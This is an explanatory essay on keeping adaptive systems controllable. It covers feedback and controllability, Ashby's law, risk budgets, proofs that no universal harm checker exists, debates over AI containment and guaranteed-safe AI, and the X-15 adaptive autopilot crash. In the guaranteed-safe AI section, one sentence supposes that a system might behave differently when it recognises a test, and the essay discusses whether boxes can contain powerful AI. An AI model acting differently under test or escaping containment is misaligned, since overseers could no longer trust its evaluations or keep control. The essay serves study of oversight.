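# Keeping adaptive systems controllable when their risks cannot be eliminated

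## What it means to control a system that adapts

Controlling a system means acting on it so that it behaves in a desired way, and continuing to act as conditions change. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to do this, covers systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and power grids. Some systems are adaptive, meaning that they change their own parameters or behaviour in response to what they observe. Examples include an autopilot that retunes itself in flight and a software agent that revises its plan after every result.

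Adaptation is useful because nobody can foresee all the conditions a system will meet. But it also means that the system in use may differ from the one engineers tested. Since no designer can remove every risk, many aim instead to keep people able to steer and stop the system, and to keep the remaining harm under some limit.

An office with a thermostat has all the basic parts of a control system. In the example from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the office has to stay within 2°C of 20°C. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a system's state as the least information about the past needed to predict how the past will affect the future. For the office, that is roughly the air temperature, though a better model would add the heat stored in the walls. The input is whatever acts on the system from outside, here heating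 or cooling. The output is what someone can measure, here the thermometer reading. A controller turns readings into inputs. Engineers call this arrangement feedback because each input changes the next reading, which sets the next input.

A controller that responds too strongly can make the error grow. Let the error e be 20 minus the reading. Every few minutes the controller delivers k·e units of heat (or cooling, when e is negative), where k, the gain, is a fixed setting. If each unit of heat warms the room by g degrees and the weather has no effect, the next error is (1 − gk)·e. With g = 1 and k = 0.5, the error halves at every step. When gk is between 1 and 2, the temperature overshoots, but by less each time. When gk is above 2, the overshoots grow.

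Suppose the controller adjusts k itself, raising it when errors shrink too slowly and lowering it when the temperature overshoots. Someone opens a window, three quarters of the heat escapes, and g drops to 0.25. The controller raises k to 4, which makes gk equal to 1 and corrects each error in a single step. Then someone shuts the window. With g back at 1 and k still at 4, gk is 4, and the next error is −3e. A room 1°C too cold becomes 3°C too warm, then 9°C too cold, and the swings keep growing until k comes down or the equipment reaches its power limit. Every part worked as designed, but k is now part of the system's state rather than a fixed setting. Its value depends on what has happened to the system, so an engineer who checked it in the morning knows little about it at noon.

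Some controllers are optimisers, meaning that they select actions or parameters because they score well on some measure. Suppose the score is the average gap between the thermometer reading and 20°C. Warming only the corner where the thermometer hangs scores as well as warming the whole building, and costs less. The reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for comfort, and comfort leaves out the energy bill, the noise of the fans, the stale air and the fire door that ought to stay shut. The designers can add a term to the score for each of these, but people tend to find out what they care about when it goes missing, so the list has no natural end. Some goals cannot be written down in advance. Chin and colleagues point out that a mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without knowing which theorem it will be.

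Specifications are almost always incomplete. This matters little for an ordinary thermostat because it can only heat and cool. The problem grows with the number of things a system can do, since each new ability gives it another way to score well while damaging something the score omits.

### Reaching a state

The word "controllability" has two meanings, and an argument about one of them often proves nothing about the other. The mathematical one, state controllability, is the property that some sequence of inputs can move a system from any state to any other. (Gilbert (1963) quotes an early definition of Kalman's in nearly those words, with the proviso that the move takes a finite time.)

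Kalman worked with linear systems, which in today's notation look like this:

x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x is a list of n numbers giving the state, x' is its rate of change, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the state evolves without input, B how the input affects it, and C which parts of it appear in the measurements. If these matrices do not change over time, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix formed by placing the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n. The rank is the number of independent directions among those columns. B gives the directions in which the input pushes the state directly, AB gives the directions into which the system's own motion then carries that push, and each later term carries it one step further. Terms beyond Aⁿ⁻¹B add no new independent directions.

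Take a trolley on a frictionless track, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and a push u:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u

The push acts only on velocity, so B is the column (0, 1) and AB is (1, 0). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the trolley is controllable, even though nothing pushes on its position directly. For example, a push of strength 1 for one second, followed by a push of strength −1 for another second, moves the trolley one metre from rest to rest.

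Compare this system:

x₁' = −x₁ + u, x₂' = −2·x₂

Now B is (1, 0) and AB is (−1, 0). These lie along the same line, so the rank is 1. The input cannot affect x₂, directly or through x₁. This is harmless here because x₂ decays on its own, to about 14 per cent of its starting value after one unit of time. If −2 is replaced with +2, the rank is still 1, but x₂ grows more than sevenfold in the same time and no input can stop it. The test shows that part of the system is beyond the input's control, but whether this matters depends on what that part does on its own.

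Passing the test also guarantees less than the name suggests. The trolley can reach the state "one metre along, moving at one metre per second", but it cannot stay there because it is moving. The test also sets no limit on the strength of the push. With a push of at most 1, a trolley starting from rest can travel no more than half a metre in one second, or a quarter of a metre if it has to be at rest again by the end. The reachable set, which contains all the states the available inputs can produce, is often much smaller than the rank implies.

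The companion property, observability, is whether the state can be worked out from the outputs and known inputs. Kalman gives an example of a system that is neither controllable nor observable, an electrical network with one inductor and one capacitor matched so that the network behaves like a plain resistor. An operator can use the applied voltage to change the sum of the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but can't detect that change in the measured current. The difference between the flux and the charge does affect the current, but the voltage can't change it.

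Kalman proved that testing a linear system by recording its responses to inputs, starting from rest, identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. When the coefficients change over time, the same record of responses can even belong to two systems, one stable and the other unstable. The problem is harder still for adaptive controllers. The self-adjusting thermostat delivers heat equal to k times e, and because both quantities vary, the combined system is nonlinear. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear version of the problem. Control theorists have since found tests for nonlinear systems, though many of them hold only near a given state.

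### Having someone in charge

The other sense of controllability concerns authority. Human control, in this sense, is people's ability to stop, override, redirect or constrain a running system. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write technical standards together, devoted a specification to it, TS 8200. Published as ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), it covers the observability of a system's state, the transfer of control and what that transfer costs, and how to react to uncertainty while the transfer is under way. (In a similar spirit, Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, ask that AI systems remain reliably open to interruption and correction while they run.)

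In ISO/IEC's draft of the same title (2023), a controller is an authorised human or other external agent, whereas control engineers usually use the word for a device. A control point is a part of the system's interface where the controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over. The transfer alone does not steer the system. A safe state involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control and does not lead to either. Every other state counts as unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain, so anyone who wants to keep the system running must show that its state is safe.

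Controlling a system also takes resources and has side effects on the world outside it, and the draft counts both. For example, a night guard taking over an office's adaptive heating system might need two minutes to reach the panel and another ten to work out why the gain stands at 4, while the temperature keeps swinging. If the gain were fixed, the guard could have learned the system once. The draft sets separate requirements for systems that keep learning in use, which seems right, because the person taking over such a system has to find out how it has changed.

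A system can easily have either kind of controllability without the other. The trolley passes Kalman's test whether or not anyone has access to the motor. A furnace may have a master switch on the wall even if no input can steer dozens of its internal quantities. How useful a switch is also depends on the state it leads to. If an operator with full authority over the moving trolley cuts its power, u becomes 0, and on a frictionless track the trolley keeps rolling at the same speed. Stopping it takes a push in the opposite direction, of the right strength and duration.

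### Enough responses

The law of requisite variety, developed by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, concerns how many different things a controller must be able to do. Ashby (1956), *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, develops the law through a game. Player D, who represents disturbances, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

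| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R always wins here by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, which produces the same outcome each time. Suppose instead that D has nine rows, R still has three columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. Any one letter can then appear at most three times in the table, so it can cover at most three of the nine rows. R's answers must produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, however R plays. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

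In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn argue that a controller can need fewer responses than there are disturbances, because buffering passively absorbs some disturbances before anyone has to respond to them. Popular versions of Ashby's law ignore this when they claim, as they often do, that a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by either increasing or decreasing its random movement. Ashby's own book also allows for buffering. If a room is insulated well enough that three kinds of weather lead to the same temperature under the same heating response, nine kinds of weather need only three responses to give a single room temperature, since 9/(3 × 3) = 1.

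*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) goes further and calls the law a limited tautology that can lead designers to overlook options if they mistake it for an empirical truth. Ashby would have agreed that it is a tautology, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns the possible arrangements of a table. It is sensible to use the law as a counting rule and to check each time whether its premise about repeated outcomes holds.

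A stop button gives a person only two responses, "let it run" and "stop", but it can handle all the thousands of disturbances a complicated machine can produce if the machine always stops safely and stopping is always acceptable. The law doesn't rule this out, because its premise doesn't hold when stopping leads to the same outcome whatever the disturbance. Stopping is usually acceptable for an office heater, but not for an aircraft in flight, where a single stop button leaves most of the problem unsolved.

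Finer control is limited by how much information the controller can handle. Ashby showed that a regulator can do no more regulating than its capacity as a communication channel allows. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report on them, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' variety totals 10 million. Even if the general knew everything about the enemy, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Anyone who tries to supervise a fast adaptive system by reading its logs and approving its actions one at a time is in much the same position. The alternatives are to have something else absorb most of the variety first, or to settle for coarse commands whose possible outcomes are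 all acceptable.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues use requisite variety in a broader account of what it means for a person, a company or a country to be in control. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because they can't reliably win it.

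The paper sets four conditions for control. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Second, a working control loop must repeatedly sense the environment, decide what to do and intervene. Third, the system running this loop must have requisite variety. Here the paper usefully distinguishes what a system could do from what it will do. A heater strong enough for a blizzard is no help if its configuration never lets it run at full power, or if it checks the temperature only once a year. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who aim to arrive on time with the right parcels, but their unrelated personal goals, such as learning the guitar, need not concern the company.

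In adaptive systems, the last two conditions conflict. Giving a subsystem more freedom to respond lets it handle more disturbances, but also gives it more ways to interfere with the rest of the system. Tighter rules keep it coordinated with the other subsystems but reduce the range of situations it can handle. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that the higher-level loop has to keep managing. They also conclude that absolute control is impossible because no goal is certain to be achieved, no loop runs without faults, no system has a response to everything, and delegating work means giving some power away.

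That conclusion is hard to dispute, but the paper deliberately gives no general threshold for "reliably", leaving it to whoever sets the goal. A thermostat that fails once a winter is reliable enough for an office but not for a vaccine store. People need numbers to say how much failure is tolerable and to find out whether a system stays within that limit.

### Envelopes and budgets

A system's safe operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers judge it safe to run. Ashby had a similar idea, that a good regulator always keeps outcomes within the set compatible with an organism's survival. For the office, the envelope might be air temperatures between 5°C and 35°C, which allows for discomfort but keeps the pipes from freezing.

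Often the envelope has to depend on several quantities at once. If the trolley is heading towards a wall and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. One metre from the wall, any speed above about 1.4 metres per second is outside the envelope, even though the trolley hasn't hit anything and still passes Kalman's test. At 2 metres per second from that distance, it will hit the wall whatever anyone does. If the brakes fade to half strength, the limit drops to 1 metre per second, so a controller using last month's estimate of the brakes may let the trolley leave the true envelope while all its readings look normal.

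Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place. A risk budget is a stated ceiling on the probability of harm, or on its expected amount. Suppose the owner of a building with ten heaters accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any of them starts a fire. (The figures are invented, and real budgets must meet legal tests of acceptable risk.) Split equally, the budget allows each heater a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. Suppose each heater has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a fault that would start a fire unless a cut-out device stopped it, and the device fails 1 in 1,000 times that it is needed. If the fault and the device's failure are independent, the residual risk per heater is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000 per year, and the building just meets its budget.

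That result depends mostly on the heater and the cut-out failing independently. Suppose that one heater fault in a hundred comes from a power surge that also destroys the cut-out. The cut-out now fails in about 1.1 per cent of the cases where it is needed. The risk per heater rises to roughly 11 in 100,000, which puts the building at eleven times its risk budget, even though each component is as reliable as before when tested alone.

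Adaptation also undermines another part of the calculation. The 1 in 100 figure comes from heaters running at particular settings. A controller that retunes itself may drive them harder, or switch them on and off more often, and then the figure no longer applies. The owner can try to prove that the budget holds for every setting the controller might choose, forbid the settings for which there is no proof, or watch for trouble and step in. Each option sacrifices generality, performance or time.

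Engineers, companies and legislators have tried all three, on machines that differ greatly in what they can do and how well people understand them. Their attempts bear on how far people can steer and stop a system that changes its own behaviour in pursuit of a goal nobody has fully written down, and how far they can keep the remaining harm below a limit set in advance.

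## Why no test can clear every program, and what can be proved instead

The simplest way to keep an adaptive system within its risk budget would be to use a universal checker, a program that reads any other program and its input data and reports whether running it would harm anyone. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) proves that nobody can build one. The proof is a short argument from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program can settle. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds, but the proof applies equally to a program of a dozen lines.

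### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to determine whether a program T will finish or run forever on an input I. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every T and I. If such a program existed, called Halt, somebody could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take a program's text and use Halt to check whether that program would finish with its own text as input. It would loop forever if Halt's answer was yes and stop if the answer was no. Given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of what Halt predicted, so Halt's answer would be wrong.

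Alfonseca and colleagues show that anyone with a perfect harm checker could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether program R, running on data D, harms people.
2. Take any T and I, and write a program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, calls HarmHumans(), a routine that does some definite harm. T runs sealed off from the world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
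3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes on I.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore settles whether T finishes. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, suppose T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmless because the theorem is true, so the search never ends. But to clear it in 1980, a checker would have needed a proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had sought for more than three centuries.

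The argument is a case of Rice's theorem, which says that a property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues' summary leaves out the restriction to what programs compute, so it wrongly includes properties that are easy to check, such as how many lines a program has or whether its text contains the word "HarmHumans". To see why the theorem holds for a property such as printing "launch" on some input, suppose program P has that property. We can build a new program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like P. The new program has the property only if T finishes, because otherwise it never prints anything. A test for the property would therefore again solve the halting problem. Changing the definition of harm won't avoid this problem as long as the definition depends on what programs eventually do.

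### Choosing what to run

The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, never errs and gives a verdict on every program, but a checker that sometimes gives up is still possible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for *some* inputs. A cautious checker could reject every program whose text mentions HarmHumans. It would reject the harmless Fermat program, but if HarmHumans is the only way to do harm, and programs can't rewrite themselves, it would never pass a harmful one. Compilers work like this when they reject programs whose data types don't match, including some that would have run without trouble. Programmers accept this because they can rewrite the program until it passes.

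Designers can also limit the number of steps a program runs. Whether HaltHarm does harm within its first million steps is decidable, because a tester can run it in isolation for that long and watch. If the program also receives one bit of input at each step, even 100 steps allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different histories, which would take too long to try one by one. The question is still decidable, and a good proof can often cover all the histories at once. An operator can also avoid the need for prediction by removing HarmHumans from the machine or putting a lock on it that only a person can open.

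Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this, arguing that formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input and be able to simulate any other program, and they think machines need this freedom to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. But a machine could simulate any program without being able to take every action a program might call for. The reduction requires a HarmHumans call after the simulation, and a designer can leave that call out.

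One of the paper's examples now gives less reason for pessimism. Among all programs of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape. No algorithm can find the busy beaver for every size. In 2016 the best known five-state machine left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 other machines that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of these cases with a computer-checked proof and confirmed that the best known machine was the busy beaver, though the general problem remains undecidable.

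The objection about the state of the world is harder to answer, because knowing whether an action hurts someone requires facts about people that no one can learn from reading code.

### Two broader claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes much broader claims in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that no box will hold a powerful system. His evidence for the second claim includes a reported consensus among researchers that nobody can confine such a system for good. He also concedes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. So the claim that no box will hold rests largely on expert judgement about the boxes people are likely to build. That judgement may be right, but better boxes could change it, while they could not affect the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

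Critics of Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments say the arguments' premises are too strong to reveal much about real systems. The arguments also rule out only full control. Chin and colleagues likewise concluded that absolute control is impossible, which is true even of an office thermostat. These proofs don't address whether a system's risk can be kept below 1 in 10,000 per year.

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, bases an argument known as substrate needs convergence on the physical needs of machines. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument without endorsing it. Making computer chips takes extreme heat, and machinery in general does well in conditions that would kill people. If machines become able to maintain and replace themselves without human help, parts whose side effects happen to favour their own survival and copying will become more common, whatever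 goals anyone gave the system. A built-in control loop can correct only the effects that it can model and detect, and Landry holds that these will always be too few. Over time, the machines would make the planet uninhabitable for people.

Skeptics answer that this is a danger but not a logical impossibility. Societies can resist tempting incentives for many generations (one skeptic cited the sacred cows of India), and designers could try to build similar restraint into machines. Landry's defenders reply that the restraint would have to survive selection, and that a few deviant lineages of machines would be enough to undo it.

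The dispute is about whether error correction can outpace selection. Selection needs variation that gets copied, and checksums can make undetected copying errors in a file extremely rare. But checksums don't address worn hardware or changes that a system makes on purpose as it learns. Nobody has shown that selection must outpace correction. The argument assumes machinery that no longer needs people, so it is mostly a reason not to build such machinery and has little bearing on systems that still depend on people for power and parts.

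### Asking for a proof first

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that developers of safety-critical AI should provide a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

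A trolley heading towards a wall is a small example. Suppose the world model is that the brakes can always slow it by at least 0.5 metres per second every second, and the specification is that it never hits the wall. The trolley then needs at most v² metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. A gate between the controller and the motor can therefore approve a push only if v² will still be no more than the distance left after the push, and apply the brakes otherwise. A few lines of algebra show that the trolley never hits the wall. This proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it still holds as the controller learns, provided the controller can't alter the gate. Safety filters on aircraft use the same idea. But if the trolley's brakes fade to 0.4, the world model is wrong, and the trolley can crash even though the proof is valid.

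Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
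| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc testing | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure |

Testing alone provides limited evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles of driving without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of passing that test, and the usual 95 per cent confidence supports only a limit of about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. A system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during one.

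A safety proof depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. Over an hour, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most 0.36 per cent. Over a year, (1 − ε)ⁿ is practically zero, so the bound is useless. Keeping the chance of failure within 1 in 10,000 per year would require an ε of about 3 in a trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

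Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods don't lower the yearly total by themselves, since the hours multiply up again. They help only if each new check can catch a model that has gone wrong. The paper also asks for monitoring during operation and a trustworthy backup system, because nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. (Other researchers compute risk bounds from agents' logs, which avoids modelling the world but brings back some of the assumptions of testing.)

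### People, biology and the missing parts of the specification

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can represent people or other living things in symbols accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only faults in the code. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

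Proving safety is much harder in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that such a simulation is unnecessary, because a biosafety board could list permitted sequences and the proof would only have to show that the synthesiser makes nothing else.

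That question is about a device and its software, and it looks answerable. But Dickson was criticising a position that people do hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives as examples an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound, and an AI that designs provably safe ways to stabilise the climate. The list also depends on the board getting the biology right. The board might approve a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, or two short sequences that somebody can join into a dangerous one.

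To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that contains a set of possible behaviours, without guessing which is likely, and a verifier that checks the specification against all of them. If a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, a car that needs two seconds to stop has to keep a circle with a radius of 6 metres clear. This works because physics limits what pedestrians can do, but there is no such limit in conversation. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, including violently, the system can pass the check only by sending no messages.

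Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on the post asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set certain to contain every real reaction yet small enough to be useful. This is probably the best question anyone has put to the programme. Another comment dismissed useful sound approximations as infeasible but supported monitoring for anomalies during operation.

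Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. First, an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate enough world models are possible. Second, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply is fair, but the first has a gap, because a system can succeed by trying things and correcting itself, and an accurate model inside it is of little use to people who can't read it. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, since errors in memory, evaluation or feedback can also cause unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates.

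Critics sometimes exaggerate what the proposal promises. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson that the goal is a quantified bound, and that the specification may allow some probability of harm. This fits the idea of a risk budget, but it does not settle whether anyone can compute a trustworthy bound for the open world.

The specification also has gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they can't easily formalise a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and that a proxy for harm can stop matching actual harm once a system optimises against it. They suggest using several specifications at once, or deliberately strict ones that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimising further brings it no benefit. These measures reduce the damage from a bad specification,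 but they don't reveal what its writers forgot.

### Cheap proofs

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). At that rate, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project of the American defence research agency DARPA that built on such work. Expert attackers failed to break the project's verified flight software, including software on a manned helicopter.

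AI has reduced the work needed to prove that code is correct. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used AI with no special training in theorem proving to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Researchers have also moved on to harder material. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 proof tasks from 23 real software projects.

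Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. A model can cheat on tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case. People can therefore use a system much more capable than themselves, as long as they can state the question formally.

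The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its original 2024 plan was to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI to write the proofs. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have most of the needed abilities anyway.

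ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the May 2026 programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

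By December 2026 the programme was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. It is due to end in late 2027. Work on theory continues, though ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of those projects as closed. The change of direction is sensible, but the programme now mostly tests the idea where Dickson's objections are weakest, because a model can be nearly exact for a program but not for a hospital or a voter reading a chatbot's message.

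Even so, narrow proofs can make human control easier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research goals and points out that a guarantee for only some modules leaves fewer degrees of freedom for people to control. In Ashby's terms, the guarantee absorbs some of the variety that would otherwise reach the operator.

As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more what they prove. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For example, a program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged would satisfy the zlib theorem. The theorem also sets no limit on memory, so it doesn't protect against a small, malicious file that expands until it fills the disk.

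## The X-15's self-adjusting autopilot and the crash of 1967

Engineers flew adaptive controllers, which retune themselves while they run, before anyone could prove them stable. One was Honeywell's MH-96 autopilot, which flew on the X-15, a single-seat rocket plane. A B-52 bomber carried each X-15 to about 14 kilometres and released it. NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s on 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching altitudes of up to 108 kilometres and speeds of up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. The third plane, the only one with the MH-96, broke up on its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams.

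### Turning up the gain until the plane shakes

The X-15 steered with its tail, which worked well in thick air but hardly at all near the top of a flight. The turning rate produced by each degree of tail movement could fall almost to zero and recover within minutes, so a control gain that suited one part of a flight was wrong for another. On the other two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains by hand.

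When the pilot moved the stick, the MH-96 used a simple model of the response NASA wanted to calculate how fast the plane should turn. It subtracted the actual rate of turn, multiplied the difference by a gain k and moved the tail by that amount. In a steady turn, the plane achieves gk/(1 + gk) of the requested rate, where g is the rate of turn produced by each unit of tail movement. If gk is 9, the plane achieves 90 per cent of the requested rate, and if g halves, it still achieves 82 per cent. A high gain therefore makes the plane feel much the same to the pilot even when air conditions change.

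But a gain that is too high makes the plane oscillate, and the gain at which this starts, the critical gain, changes with air conditions. To find it, the MH-96 used a filter to isolate the part of the control signal at the frequencies where oscillation would first appear. The autopilot raised the gain while this filtered signal stayed below a preset level and lowered the gain when the signal rose above that level. By design, this kept the plane close to instability in flight, with a small, steady oscillation (a limit cycle) indicating the critical gain.

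NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the autopilot a mostly favourable review. Engineers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data to design it, and it coped with most changes to the plane. In a simulator, pilots could use it to fly versions of the X-15 that were otherwise impossible to control. The autopilot helped most during re-entry, when it damped the plane's swings before the air thickened. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system.

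The adaptation also made faults harder for pilots to notice. When one of two parallel channels failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Pilots noticed one of the ten electronic faults found over the 65 flights. They were also uneasy about losing familiar cues, such as the change in pitch when the landing gear comes down, which the autopilot cancelled.

The bigger trouble was that the gain often wandered away from its critical value. The strength of a signal in one band of frequencies is a proxy for closeness to instability, and it could be wrong in both directions. Sharp stick movements and electrical noise put energy into the band, so the autopilot lowered the gain when the plane needed it. Slack in the mechanical linkages hid small oscillations, so during re-entry the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened. A large command could also saturate the electronics and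 mask the oscillation altogether, and the autopilot then went on raising a gain that was already too high. On two flights this left the plane uncontrollable in roll for a short time. (The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when pitch used up all their movement there was none left for roll.)

### Flight 3-65

Adams dropped away from the B-52 at 10:30:07 on 15 November 1967. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip started to arc exactly a minute later, at about 27 kilometres, and sent electrical noise through the plane's systems for nearly three minutes. The motor was an ordinary commercial part. It had flown at lower altitudes without incident, but nobody had tested it in the thin air where its high voltage could arc (NASA, 2015).

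Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. He continued the planned experiments and banked further than intended while rocking the wings. The nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted swings, and fifteen seconds later ground control told him he was "looking real good".

For one of the experiments, he had switched his main attitude indicator to the seldom-used one of its two modes. Nothing on the instrument showed which mode it was in. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the small thrusters that steer the plane in thin air. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he probably read the indicator as if it were in its normal mode, and so failed to correct the drift. He also seems to have forgotten the required step of disengaging the MH-96.

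At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin, while travelling at nearly five times the speed of sound. After three turns the plane came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, and for seven seconds it may have been recoverable. Then the MH-96 went into a violent limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds later the plane began to break up.

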